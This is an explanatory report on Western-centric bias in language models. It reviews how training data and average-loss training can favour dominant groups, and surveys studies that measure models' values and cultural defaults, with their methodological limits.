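# Western-centric bias in language models, and whether targeted sampling and distributionally robust optimisation can correct it

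## What is Western-centric bias, and why might ordinary training produce it?

A language model has a Western-centric bias when its values, examples or accuracy systematically fit Western countries better than others. Language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn statistical patterns from a very large body of text and use them to produce new text. People use these models in most countries, but *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025) describes their training text as coming mostly from Western web users writing in English. Many researchers suspect that this narrow range of sources explains the bias.

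"Systematic" in this definition means that the pattern holds over many questions. A single answer that would suit Ohio better than Osaka is very little evidence of bias. The bias is also always relative, because calling a model Western-centric means claiming that it fits Western countries better than it fits somewhere else.

### Four things the phrase covers

Researchers use the term "Western-centric bias" loosely. Bhandari (2025), in *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias*, surveyed 20 papers from that year and found no common definition. Some researchers meant misaligned values, while others meant a preference for Western names and places, lower accuracy on non-Western material, or lower scores for job candidates whose English follows Indian rather than British habits. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues,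 2026) defines Western bias more explicitly than most, as a default to Western values, norms, entities and practices, even when the prompt names no culture or names a non-Western one. That definition still combines things that researchers measure differently and that may have different causes.

A model's "values" here are the pattern in its answers to questions about what is good, fair or acceptable, whether or not it holds convictions. Researchers often take these questions from surveys of people, such as the World Values Survey, which has collected answers in dozens of countries. One question is whether most people can be trusted or whether you need to be very careful. Researchers can then compare the model's answers with those from each country to see which they most resemble.

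A language model uses defaults when the user leaves details unspecified. If someone asks for a short story about a wedding without naming a country, and the model writes about a bride in white marrying in a church, it has used a Western default. One such story is harmless, but the bias lies in how often the model fills in missing details the same way, across names, meals, holidays and professions.

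Accuracy concerns questions that have right answers, such as what people in a certain region eat at a certain festival or what a gesture means there. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) separates this factual knowledge from values because values supply principles for judging and guiding behaviour. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) likewise separates what a model can retrieve about a culture from the values it encodes. A model could pass an exam on Confucian family duties and still answer like a Californian when surveyed on how much children owe their parents.

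A model can also give some users worse help than others, even when the task has nothing to do with culture. If two people ask for a cover letter, for example, the one who writes less fluent English might get a worse letter. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) studies a gap of this sort. Researchers on algorithmic harm call this quality-of-service harm, which *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) defines as a system's disproportionate underperformance for certain social groups. Besides the worse answer, the harm can include alienation and the extra work that some users must do to get what others get at once (*The Generative AI Ethics Playbook*, 2025).

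Success means something different for each kind of bias, and a remedy for one may leave the others unchanged. For factual questions, such as those about Senegal, the goal is more correct answers. Survey questions about trust have no correct answer in that sense, so a developer who wants to "fix" a model's stated values must first say whose values it should express, if any. For defaults, the developer must choose proportions, such as how many of the weddings a model describes should be Hindu when the user doesn't specify a tradition. For quality of help, the natural target is equal quality for all users.

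### WEIRD, and how it differs from Western

Much of this research borrows the term WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialised, Rich and Democratic) from psychology. In *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan criticised behavioural scientists for drawing conclusions about humans in general from samples of people in WEIRD societies, who were frequent outliers on measures from visual perception to fairness and moral reasoning. The worry about language models is similar. If one population supplies most of the data, the result describes that population, even if it is presented as more general.

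WEIRD and Western overlap without being the same. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, score each letter separately for every country:

- Western is a yes-or-no variable that follows the political scientist Samuel Huntington's division of the world into civilisations.
- Educated is the mean number of years of schooling among adults.
- Industrialised is a United Nations index of competitiveness in manufacturing.
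- Rich is national income per person, adjusted for prices.
- Democratic is a political-rights score from the American non-profit Freedom House.

On this scheme, Japan ranks among the high-WEIRD countries although it is not Western. So if a model's answers resemble those of WEIRD countries, the resemblance could be due to wealth or schooling as much as to Western culture.

People may also be tempted to use the label to divide the world in two, which Henrich (2024) advises against in *WEIRD*, an encyclopedia entry. "Non-WEIRD" societies have no more in common than "non-penguins", a class that would include both cobras and robins. Human variation also does not necessarily run along a single line from WEIRD to non-WEIRD. Henrich regards the term as a way to make researchers think about their samples, not as a scientific category.

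### How developers train a language model

Developers first collect text, largely from the internet, then clean it, remove duplicates and decide how much of each source to use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the two broad phases of training that follow. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. At each position in a passage, it gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by training it on example answers, on judgements by people or other AI models about which of two answers is better, and on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result.

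Many developers disclose little about these steps, but the Allen Institute for AI has made the data and code for its Olmo 3 models public. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The models then train on 100 billion tokens of selected material on subjects such as mathematics and code, and on another 50 or 100 billion tokens to learn to handle long documents. Post-training uses example answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning, in which good outputs earn a numerical reward. For the larger model, all the training before post-training took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine.

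Western material can enter at any of these points. People outside WEIRD countries are less likely to be literate, to use the internet or to write things that AI companies can easily obtain, as Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia note, so the raw text already under-represents them. Developers then choose which text to keep and which outputs to discourage. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* argues that these choices bring the developers' own norms into the model, and the developers are typically Western.

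### Why a large group dominates the average

Most of this training chooses the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible, where the loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction was. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation, and a plainer name is average-loss training. In pretraining, the loss is the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what occurred. The log loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01.

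Suppose that every training example belongs to some group g, such as a country or a language. (Which groups to count is a hard question in its own right.) Write p_g for the group's share of the examples and R_g for the mean loss on them. The mean loss over all the data, R, is then a weighted sum over the groups:

R = Σ p_g R_g

With two groups, A and B, this is R = p_A R_A + p_B R_B, where p_A and p_B are each group's share of the data. The formula contains no preference for any culture, and training can favour one group without anyone intending it.

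Suppose group A supplies 90% of the examples and group B 10%, and an adjustment lowers A's loss by 0.01 while raising B's by 0.08. The average loss, weighted by these shares, changes by −0.009 + 0.008 = −0.001, so the adjustment counts as an improvement in training, even though B's loss rises eight times as much as A's falls. The average gets worse only if B's loss rises more than nine times as much as A's falls. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses the term representation disparity for a low average loss that conceals a high loss for a small group. Its example is a speech recogniser with high overall accuracy but many errors on minority accents.

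The weights matter only where groups A and B would give different answers to questions the model can't tell apart. If the same parameters serve both groups equally well, as they might for arithmetic, the best model is the same whatever the shares are.

### A worked example

Take a yes-or-no question. Group A supplies 90% of the data and says yes 80% of the time. Group B supplies 10% and says yes 30% of the time. The model cannot tell which group a question comes from, so it must give yes a single probability, q, for everybody. The mean losses are:

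R_A = −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

R_B = −0.3 ln q − 0.7 ln(1 − q)

Weighting them by 0.9 and 0.1 and adding gives:

R = −0.75 ln q − 0.25 ln(1 − q)

The 0.75 is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3, the proportion of yes answers in the pooled data. Setting the derivative, −0.75/q + 0.25/(1 − q), equal to zero gives the minimum at q = 0.75.

| Group | Share of data | People who say yes | Model's probability of yes | Gap | Mean log loss | Lowest possible loss |
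|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 75% | 5 points | 0.507 | 0.500 |
| B | 10% | 30% | 75% | 45 points | 1.057 | 0.611 |

The model's prediction of 75% yes matches the pooled answers, but it is 5 points from A's rate and 45 points from B's. A's loss is almost as low as any prediction could make it, while B's is far above its minimum. The gap widens further if the model always outputs its most probable answer, because it will then answer yes every time, even for B, where 70% of people would say no.

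All of this assumes that the model cannot tell the groups apart. If it has a reliable clue, such as the language of the question or the name of a country, and enough answers from B to learn from, the same average-loss training will push it towards 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B, even if B's share of the data is small. That is possible in principle, but the clue is often weak, because a question typed in English in Nairobi may look just like one typed in Leeds. Even when the clue is clear, there may be too little data from many groups for the model to learn their answers.

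Each group's share of the data can also change over time. Hashimoto and colleagues consider a service that is repeatedly retrained on its users' data. People who get poor results tend to leave, so their group supplies less data, and the next version may serve the remaining members even worse. If B's share in the example fell from 10% to 5%, the model's probability of yes would rise to 0.775 and its distance from B would rise to 47.5 points.

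### The hypothesis and the two remedies

The training-data hypothesis is that data from dominant groups shape how a model generalises to other cultures, beyond giving those groups more weight in pooled answers. Under this hypothesis, a model that has processed a thousand descriptions of American weddings and three of Malian ones would use the American ones to fill in details of a Malian wedding, even when the prompt names Mali.

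If that is right, changing the data mixture should change the lean, and models trained largely on Chinese or Arabic text should lean less towards the West. The hypothesis is most plausible for accuracy, since a model can hardly be accurate about things absent from its training data. It is more open to dispute for stated values. Post-training decisions might account for some of the lean, and *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) attributes the lean in survey answers more to the survey instrument than to the composition of the training data.

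Two remedies act on different parts of the weighted sum. Targeted sampling changes the weights. Developers collect, select or repeat data from chosen groups so that those groups make up a larger share of the data than they would by default. In the worked example, extra answers from B would lower the model's 0.75 towards 0.3.

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the highest expected loss over a specified set of possible data distributions, instead of the average loss. When that set consists of all mixtures of predefined groups, DRO minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss, however small its share of the data.

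## Do the values that models express lean Western?

Since 2023, most studies that compare models' survey answers with people's have placed models closer to rich Western countries than to African or Middle Eastern ones. Researchers disagree about how precisely this method can place any single model and how much of the Western lean comes from the test itself.

### Surveys and the cultural map

The human answers usually come from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have run in waves since 1981. For the seventh wave, between 2017 and 2022, they questioned representative samples of adults in each country, mostly face to face at home, about religion, family, politics, trust and other topics. The European Values Study includes many of the same questions, and researchers often merge the two datasets as the Integrated Values Surveys.

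The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of these questions to place countries on a map with two axes. The horizontal axis runs from survival values on the left, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values on the right, which include trust in other people, support for gender equality, and tolerance of foreigners and gay people. The vertical axis runs from traditional values at the bottom, which include religion, national pride and deference to authority, to secular-rational values at the top, which include greater acceptance of divorce and abortion. Sweden is far to the right and Russia is to the left. The United States is also on the right, but lower than most rich countries because its people are more religious and more patriotic.

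A population's position on the map also correlates with its prosperity. According to the World Values Survey Association, populations that grow richer and better educated tend to move from the lower left towards the upper right over generations.

Eight of the ten questions ask how happy people are, whether most people can be trusted, whether more respect for authority would be good, whether they have signed a petition, how important God is in their lives, how proud they are of their nationality, and how justifiable homosexuality and abortion are. The other two ask them to choose their country's most important aims from a short list and to choose the qualities children should learn at home.

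Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed models on this map in four steps:

1. They put each question to the model with fixed answer options and recorded its choice as a number, r.
2. They standardised that number against the human answers: z = (r − μ) / σ, where μ is the mean human answer and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. On a ten-point question with μ = 4 and σ = 3, an answer of 10 becomes z = 2.
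3. They combined the ten z values into two scores, PC1 and PC2, with weights from a principal component analysis of the human answers. This technique finds the weighted sums that capture as much of the variation among people as possible.
4. They rescaled the scores to the published map: x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 and y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01.

The cultural distance between a model and a country is then the straight line between their two points:

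d = √((x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²)

The two scores capture only 39% of the variation in individuals' answers, so two respondents at the same point on the map may disagree about a lot.

### What the early GPT models answered

*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared OpenAI's GPT with 94,278 people from 65 nations on 262 variables from the World Values Survey, sampling 1,000 answers from the model for each question. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group of countries that included Canada, Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest.

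They also measured how well GPT reproduced each country's pattern of answers by correlating its answers with the country's average human answers across all the variables. In the 49 countries with the necessary data, this similarity fell as cultural distance from the United States grew (r = −0.70, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation and 0 is none). It was more strongly correlated with the United Nations' Human Development Index and the logarithm of national income per person (r = 0.85 for both). These results fit an explanation based on wealth at least as well as one based on Western culture.

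GPT was an outlier among human populations on two of the main dimensions along which countries differ. A model's answers can therefore be closer to those of Americans than to those of any other population without being typical of any country.

The lean also appeared in a task that doesn't involve opinions. Given the words "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", a person may pair hair with beard because they belong to the same category, or hair with shampoo because they are used together. People in WEIRD societies pair by category more often than people elsewhere. Across 1,100 queries, GPT's pairings most resembled those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. This is a useful check because developers have little reason to train a model towards either kind of pairing, but many reasons to shape its answers on abortion.

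In the same year, Durmus and colleagues introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of questions and answers from cross-national surveys, in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. According to *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, they found that models represented opinion in some countries better than in others, even when the prompt asked for a specific country's view.

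Tao and colleagues then used the cultural map to compare five models, which OpenAI released between 2020 and 2024, with 107 countries and territories. They opened each prompt with an instruction such as "You are an average human being", in ten slightly different wordings, and averaged the resulting positions. (For GPT-3, the oldest model, they had only one wording.)

| Model | Two nearest countries | Two farthest countries | Mean distance to all countries |
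|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden (0.24), Norway (0.58) | Jordan (5.14), Libya (5.04) | 3.35 |
| GPT-4 | Australia (0.86), Iceland (0.97) | Jordan (4.19), Moldova (4.17) | 2.69 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands (0.21), Switzerland (0.28) | Jordan (4.34), Libya (4.22) | 2.71 |
| GPT-4o | Finland (0.20), Andorra (0.21) | Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) | 2.42 |

All five models leaned towards self-expression, and by similar amounts. They agreed much less on the axis from traditional to secular values. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were more secular, GPT-4-turbo was more traditional, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 were close to the global average. There was no trend over time on this axis. Naming a country in the prompt brought the models' answers closer to that country's values for most countries, but not all.

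The instruction to answer as an average human being makes it somewhat unclear what the test measures. If a model takes the words literally, its answers are an estimate of what people around the world think. If those answers are close to Finland's, the estimate is wrong, which is a problem of accuracy rather than values. Atari and colleagues found some evidence of this error. When they asked GPT how an average person might complete sentences beginning "I am", it mostly gave personal characteristics, as WEIRD people do, whereas people elsewhere more often mention family and social roles.

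### Moral estimates and everyday advice

Developers have since replaced all five of those models, and people rarely ask chatbots to answer surveys. Two studies from 2026 approach the question differently.

In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the psychologist Aliah Zewail and colleagues asked models to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would rate statements about six moral values: care, equality, proportionality (rewards in line with merit), loyalty, authority and purity. They compared these estimates with ratings given by 90,802 people. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass*, reports that the team collected 103,680 answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o and ran similar tests on models from Meta and Google.

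The models overestimated how much people in the United States, Canada and Australia care about these values overall, and underestimated it for people in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. To check whether using English caused the errors, the team recruited another 4,666 people in nine countries and questioned both them and the models in local languages. The models still underestimated how much the non-Western groups care about these moral values. A different moral questionnaire, with data from 63 countries, showed the same pattern.

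This is strong evidence of unequal accuracy, but only indirect evidence about the values models express. The human figures also have a weakness, as Dolan notes. The main survey took place online, so its participants may be better educated and more connected to the rest of the world than their neighbours, which could explain part of the apparent error.

Advice is closer to what people use chatbots for. In April 2026, Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, a woman who married six months ago faces pressure from her husband and both families to leave her job. In another, an eldest child has a job offer abroad and ageing parents who need support. The prompts represented users from ten countries, in English or the national language, with or without a sentence naming the country.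 (The paper's abstract counts seven languages, although its list of countries and languages contains nine.)

Two other language models scored each of the 840 answers on a scale from 1 (strongly collectivist advice, which puts family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist advice). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than a figure for the country's own values taken from the World Values Survey. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. By country, it was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85. Japan was the only country for which the advice was less individualist than the survey figure, by 0.43.

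These gaps are hard to trust because some of the survey figures look wrong. The method should place each country's mean answer between the two ends of the survey's scale, but for attitudes to authority China gets exactly 1.00 and Mexico exactly 5.00, which would require everyone in each national sample to give the same extreme answer. On women's careers, Germany gets a less individualist figure than Nigeria. The size of every gap and the reversal for Japan depend on these figures.

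The scores for the advice itself do not depend on them. Advice in English with no country named averaged 4.23. When the user wrote in English and named a country other than the United States, the average fell to 3.71, still above the neutral value of 3. Only Indian users received advice close to neutral, with averages between 2.93 and 3.15 depending on the language and whether the prompt named the country. So the assistants adapted to the user's country, but for most countries their advice stayed on the individualist side of neutral.

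Even this result is hard to interpret, because in many of the dilemmas the user has already said what they want. The newly married woman writes that she does not want to give up her career, and the student hates the degree their parents chose. An assistant that backs the user's wishes would score as individualist even if it had no tendency to rank personal choice above family duty. The two scoring models' ratings also correlated only moderately (r = 0.575), and the models may share whatever lean the assistants have. In one dilemma, where a user wanted to challenge a manager's bad decision, all three assistants tended to advise caution and deference, which does not fit a simple account of Western individualism.

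### How noisy the measurements are

A model's answer can depend on details that should not matter. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options in a moral dilemma from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change the results. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld.

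Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) made a broader case against cultural tests in *Randomness, Not Representation*, after trying several on five leading models. According to *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, they found failures of stability, extrapolability and steerability. A model's apparent culture can change with the design of the test, its answers on one set of issues may not predict its answers on another, and a prompt cannot reliably make it answer as people from a given culture would.

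*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, by An Duy Nguyen and Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad (August 2026), measures how far models' answers to the ten questions of the cultural map move for reasons unrelated to culture. It covers twelve models: six American, one European, four Chinese, and one that a Saudi-Chinese project had adapted for Arabic.

One such reason is chance. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so Nguyen and Ahmad asked each question ten times with the same prompt and different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices. Another is phrasing. They wrote 30 versions of the opening instruction, with ten wordings in each of three tones. The neutral tone followed Tao and colleagues. The friendly one invited the model to share its honest thoughts, and the combative one told it to answer directly and decisively. For each model m and question q they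 calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR(m, q) = (σ_seed(m, q) + σ_prompt(m, q)) / σ_culture(q)

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the model's answers across seeds, σ_prompt is their standard deviation across the 30 prompts, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the twelve models' average answers to that question. A ratio above 1 means that the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models. For GPT-4o on the question about national aims, the ratio is (0.42 + 1.14) / 0.67, or about 2.3.

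The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 model-question pairs that gave usable answers, and above 2 for 14 of them. Larger and better-known models were not always more stable. GPT-4o failed on six of the ten questions, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini failed on only two. Answers about abortion were the least reliable, with a median ratio of 1.38, while the question about children's qualities had a median of zero.

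Wording also affected the results for individual questions. In an earlier run, Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" to get around one model's refusals. When they returned to the survey's own wording, which asks how important God is, the median ratio for that question fell from 1.45 to 0.95.

Changing only the prompt's tone moved the French model Mistral-7B by 2.41 units on the map, but moved Qwen2.5-3B, a small Chinese model, by only 0.11. For comparison, Tao and colleagues found that GPT-4o was on average 2.42 units from the world's countries. A researcher who used a brusque prompt could therefore place the same model in a different cultural region from one who used a neutral prompt.

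The count of 49 depends on some choices in the formula. Nguyen and Ahmad add the two kinds of noise together, but independent sources of noise partly cancel, so the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. For GPT-4o-mini on national pride, that changes the ratio from 1.18, a failure, to 0.86, a pass. But the true ratios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 may be higher than reported, because the researchers recorded its seed noise as zero when Anthropic's interface did not let them set a seed.

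A low ratio does not guarantee a stable answer, either. On homosexuality, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer differed from its reference answer in 25 of the 29 other versions of the prompt, yet its ratio was only 0.57 because the models differed from one another even more. The ratio also measures only consistency, and a model could answer consistently without anything resembling a human value behind its answers.

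Two of the twelve models could not be placed on the map because they refused some of its questions. Llama3.1-8B refused every version of the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT-7B, the model adapted for Arabic, refused the one on national pride. These are among the questions that best separate countries. Such refusals will probably become more common as developers train models to avoid controversy, which would make the map less useful for testing them.

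### A shared direction without exact positions

These results weaken the survey evidence less than they seem to. The "signal" in the ratio's denominator is the spread between models, which does not measure how far the models as a group are from people.

Suppose that people worldwide average 4 on a ten-point question and twelve models average 8.5, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 between the models' own averages. If each model's noise is 0.6, the noise-to-signal ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and every model fails. The ratio is high because the models' averages are close together, but their mean is still 4.5 points above the human average, more than seven times the noise. A lean that all models share can therefore be clear even when the noise-to-signal ratio is very poor.

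That is roughly what happened. The ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place under neutral prompting had these coordinates:

| Model | Developer's region | x (survival to self-expression) | y (traditional to secular) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| Mistral-7B | Europe | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 |
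| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 |
| Phi3-Mini | United States | 3.00 | −1.16 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | China | 2.72 | 3.77 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Gemma2-2B | United States | 0.88 | 2.11 |

All ten models fall in the self-expressive half of the map. The average country sits at x = 0.38 because of the constant in the rescaling formula, and all ten models are to the right of that too, although Gemma2-2B is only half a unit away. Friendly and combative prompts pushed the models, on average, further towards the self-expressive and secular corner, so the choice of a neutral tone does not explain the pattern.

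The models' vertical positions vary widely, from −1.72 to 3.96. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, which belong to the same family, are 4.8 units apart, farther than GPT-4o was from Jordan in the earlier study. A statement such as "GPT-4o is closest to Finland" is more precise than the method can support. It is much safer to say that current tests place models further toward self-expression than most countries.

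Even the horizontal distances on the map are probably exaggerated, because a country's point averages thousands of people who disagree, whereas a model often gives the same answer every time. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10 for every seed and prompt. A national average could reach 10 only if everybody in the sample chose it. A model that repeats extreme answers can therefore land beyond every country on the map, as GPT-4o-mini appears to, even if its answers would not be unusual for an individual Swede.

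A more serious worry is that all the models share the same error. Averaging over many prompts reduces random noise but does not remove a fault in the questionnaire, which affects every prompt. All twelve models were told to play a human being and answered in English from fixed options. Nguyen and Ahmad therefore attribute much of the lean to the questionnaire and leave open whether the lean would persist in other languages.

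In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) asked ten models 63 questions in 11 languages, using four variants of each prompt, and collected 332,640 answers. The questions came from the World Values Survey and a questionnaire by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, and native speakers corrected the translations. The language of the prompt changed the answers, but explicitly telling a model to answer from a country's perspective brought its answers closer to that country's values than prompting in the country's language did. Combining the two worked no better than giving the instruction in English. With every kind of prompt, the models' answers stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

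Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found a similar result for one multilingual model. Its moral judgements varied with the language of the question, but they matched survey answers better in WEIRD countries than elsewhere. Atari's group has repeated its original analysis with newer models and questions in Spanish, and the technology news site IT Brief New Zealand reports that the results hardly changed. The use of English therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Fixed answer options remain a possible explanation, since most of these studies relied on them. The audit of advice did not use them and still found an individualist lean, but it had the problems described above.

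Rigouts Terryn and Bulté also found that the models gave fairly neutral answers to most questions but took progressive positions on a few issues, such as social tolerance. Two of the ten questions behind the cultural map are about homosexuality and abortion, so the map may make models look more liberal overall than a broader questionnaire would.

"Western" describes these findings only loosely. Japan was among the four closest countries in the 11-language study, and Uruguay tied with the United States as the country closest to GPT in *Which Humans?*. Uruguay is also only about 1.6 units from GPT-4o on Tao and colleagues' map, well inside the self-expressive half. The evidence better fits a lean towards rich and socially liberal societies, most of which are Western, than a lean towards the West as such.

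Models also differ in the values they express. Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, found that Western models consistently prioritised ideas such as autonomy, while Chinese models prioritised ideas such as harmony. Tan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AI models as cultural beings*, also found different cultural outlooks when they compared ChatGPT with the Chinese chatbot ErnieBot. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, by contrast, saw remarkably similar patterns in all ten models they tested, wherever the developer was based. These findings are compatible, because two models may rank harmony and autonomy differently while both express more tolerance of homosexuality than most of the world's population. But the findings do rule out the idea that every model has learned a single set of Western values.

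The evidence therefore supports the claim that models lean in a shared direction, but not a claim about any given model's exact position. This limits how well a survey can judge a remedy. If a developer retrains a model on more Nigerian data and it moves one unit towards Nigeria on the map, a change of tone in the prompt could have caused the same shift. The developer would have to run the survey before and after retraining with the same large set of prompts, preferably in more than one language, and look for a shift that clearly exceeds the normal variation in the model's answers.

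## What do models write when no country is named?

Survey answers are a poor guide to a model's defaults, meaning the details it fills in when someone asks for a story, a recipe or an email without naming a culture. A model could answer the World Values Survey as a typical Swede would and still choose Diwali whenever someone asks it to describe a festival.

### Filling the gap in an Arabic sentence

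Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Having Beer after Prayer?*, built an early test of these defaults, called CAMeL, from Arabic Twitter posts. They removed one item from each post, such as a food, drink, first name or place of worship, and compared the probabilities a model gave to Arab and Western items in the gap. The remaining text calls for an Arab item in 250 posts, while an item from any culture would fit in another 378. The title refers to a sentence about going for a drink after Islamic prayer. In most of the Arab world that would mean coffee or tea, but models suggested alcohol.

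For a sentence t, with N Arab items a_i and M Western items b_j, the Cultural Bias Score is the share of all Arab-Western pairs in which the model gives the Western item the higher probability:

CBS = (1 / (N × M)) Σ_i Σ_j 1[P(b_j | t) > P(a_i | t)]

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model gives two Arab drinks probabilities of 5% and 3%, and two Western drinks 4% and 1%. The Western drink has the higher probability in only one of the four pairs (4% against 3%), so the score is 25%.

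In the sentences that call for an Arab item, a good model should score close to 0%. Most of the models scored between 40% and 60%, including some trained only on Arabic text. Naous and colleagues interpret this as a preference for Western items, but ranking the items at random would give a score of 50%, so the scores are better evidence that the models made little use of the context. Scores on the neutral sentences were about the same, so mentioning prayer or Arab cooking hardly changed the ranking. Putting a few Arab examples before the sentence lowered most models' scores, but adding the tag "Arab" had little effect.

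### Nine Asian languages

*Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese, Urdu, Hindi, Malayalam, Marathi and Gujarati. Native speakers sorted 19,530 items into local and Western. The team adapted 2,173 passages from social media and tested four open-weight models: Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5, Aya Expanse and Gemma 3.

Where only a local item fits, the models usually ranked the Western item higher in 30–40% of pairs. That is better than chance, but the figure should have been 5% at most. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did best in Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

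The scores were only slightly higher in neutral passages. They had started well below 50%, so the typical default in these languages was still local, with the local item ahead in most pairs. The models' main failing was again that they hardly responded to context.

The score also depends on how a model splits words into tokens. Naous and colleagues multiply the probabilities of an item's tokens, so an item with three tokens of probability 0.5 scores 0.125, below a single-token item with probability 0.2. Names that split into more tokens therefore tend to score lower, whatever their culture.

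### Which countries models choose

A ranking of single items does not closely resemble what users see. For *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) collected whole answers to 1,320 questions in each of 24 languages. The questions covered 66 topics, from folklore and etiquette to working life and public health. They put all 31,680 questions to eight models from American, Canadian, French and Chinese developers, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2.

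No question names a country. One, for example, asks what the dominant religion is. The prompt tells the model to choose a place, which makes the test somewhat artificial, because a model that could have given a general answer has to pick an example. GPT-4o-mini then listed the countries in each answer. The researchers checked 264 of these results by hand and found that 98% were correct.

Most often, the models chose a country where the language of the question is official. On average, these "own" countries accounted for 66% of answers, but the figure varied widely between languages:

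| Language of the question | Own countries | Japan | United States | No country found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 31% | 27% | 19% | 2% |
| Chinese | 48% | 20% | 14% | 2% |
| Korean | 59% | 10% | 12% | 15% |
| Arabic | 69% | 5% | 4% | 5% |
| Swahili | 78% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| Assamese | 83% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Hausa | 51% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 31% |

In English, the models named Japan considerably more often than the United States, even though the United States is one of the language's own countries. When the researchers excluded each language's own countries, five of the eight models named Japan most often, two named the United States most often, and the two countries tied in the eighth.

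Earlier models seem to have adapted less to the user's language. *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues) found that when GPT models were asked questions in other languages, they often gave answers from English-speaking cultures. The change could be due to better models, or to the instruction to choose a place, which may lead a model to use clues about where the user is.

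When Tan and colleagues asked models about food, festivals and manners in English and Chinese, the Chinese prompts moved the bias towards East Asia but didn't remove it altogether. Judgements of bias can be unreliable, though. When eight language models judged the same GPT-4o answers to the English questions, the share they rated as free of cultural bias ranged from 10% to 99%. Listing the countries in an answer is much easier than judging its bias, so the Japanese-culture results are more trustworthy in this respect.

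The models also named fewer countries in languages with little text on the web. The average number of distinct countries and regions ranged from 157 in English to 38 in Amharic. This number had a rank correlation of 0.84 with a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures put the languages in exactly the same order.

### Before and after post-training

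Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also examined when the preference for Japan appears. Using only the English questions, they compared eight downloadable base models, which have only been pretrained, with their post-trained versions. On average, mentions of Japan rose from 148 to 341, and mentions of the United States from 299 to 343. The researchers conclude that post-training sharply increases the lean towards both countries.

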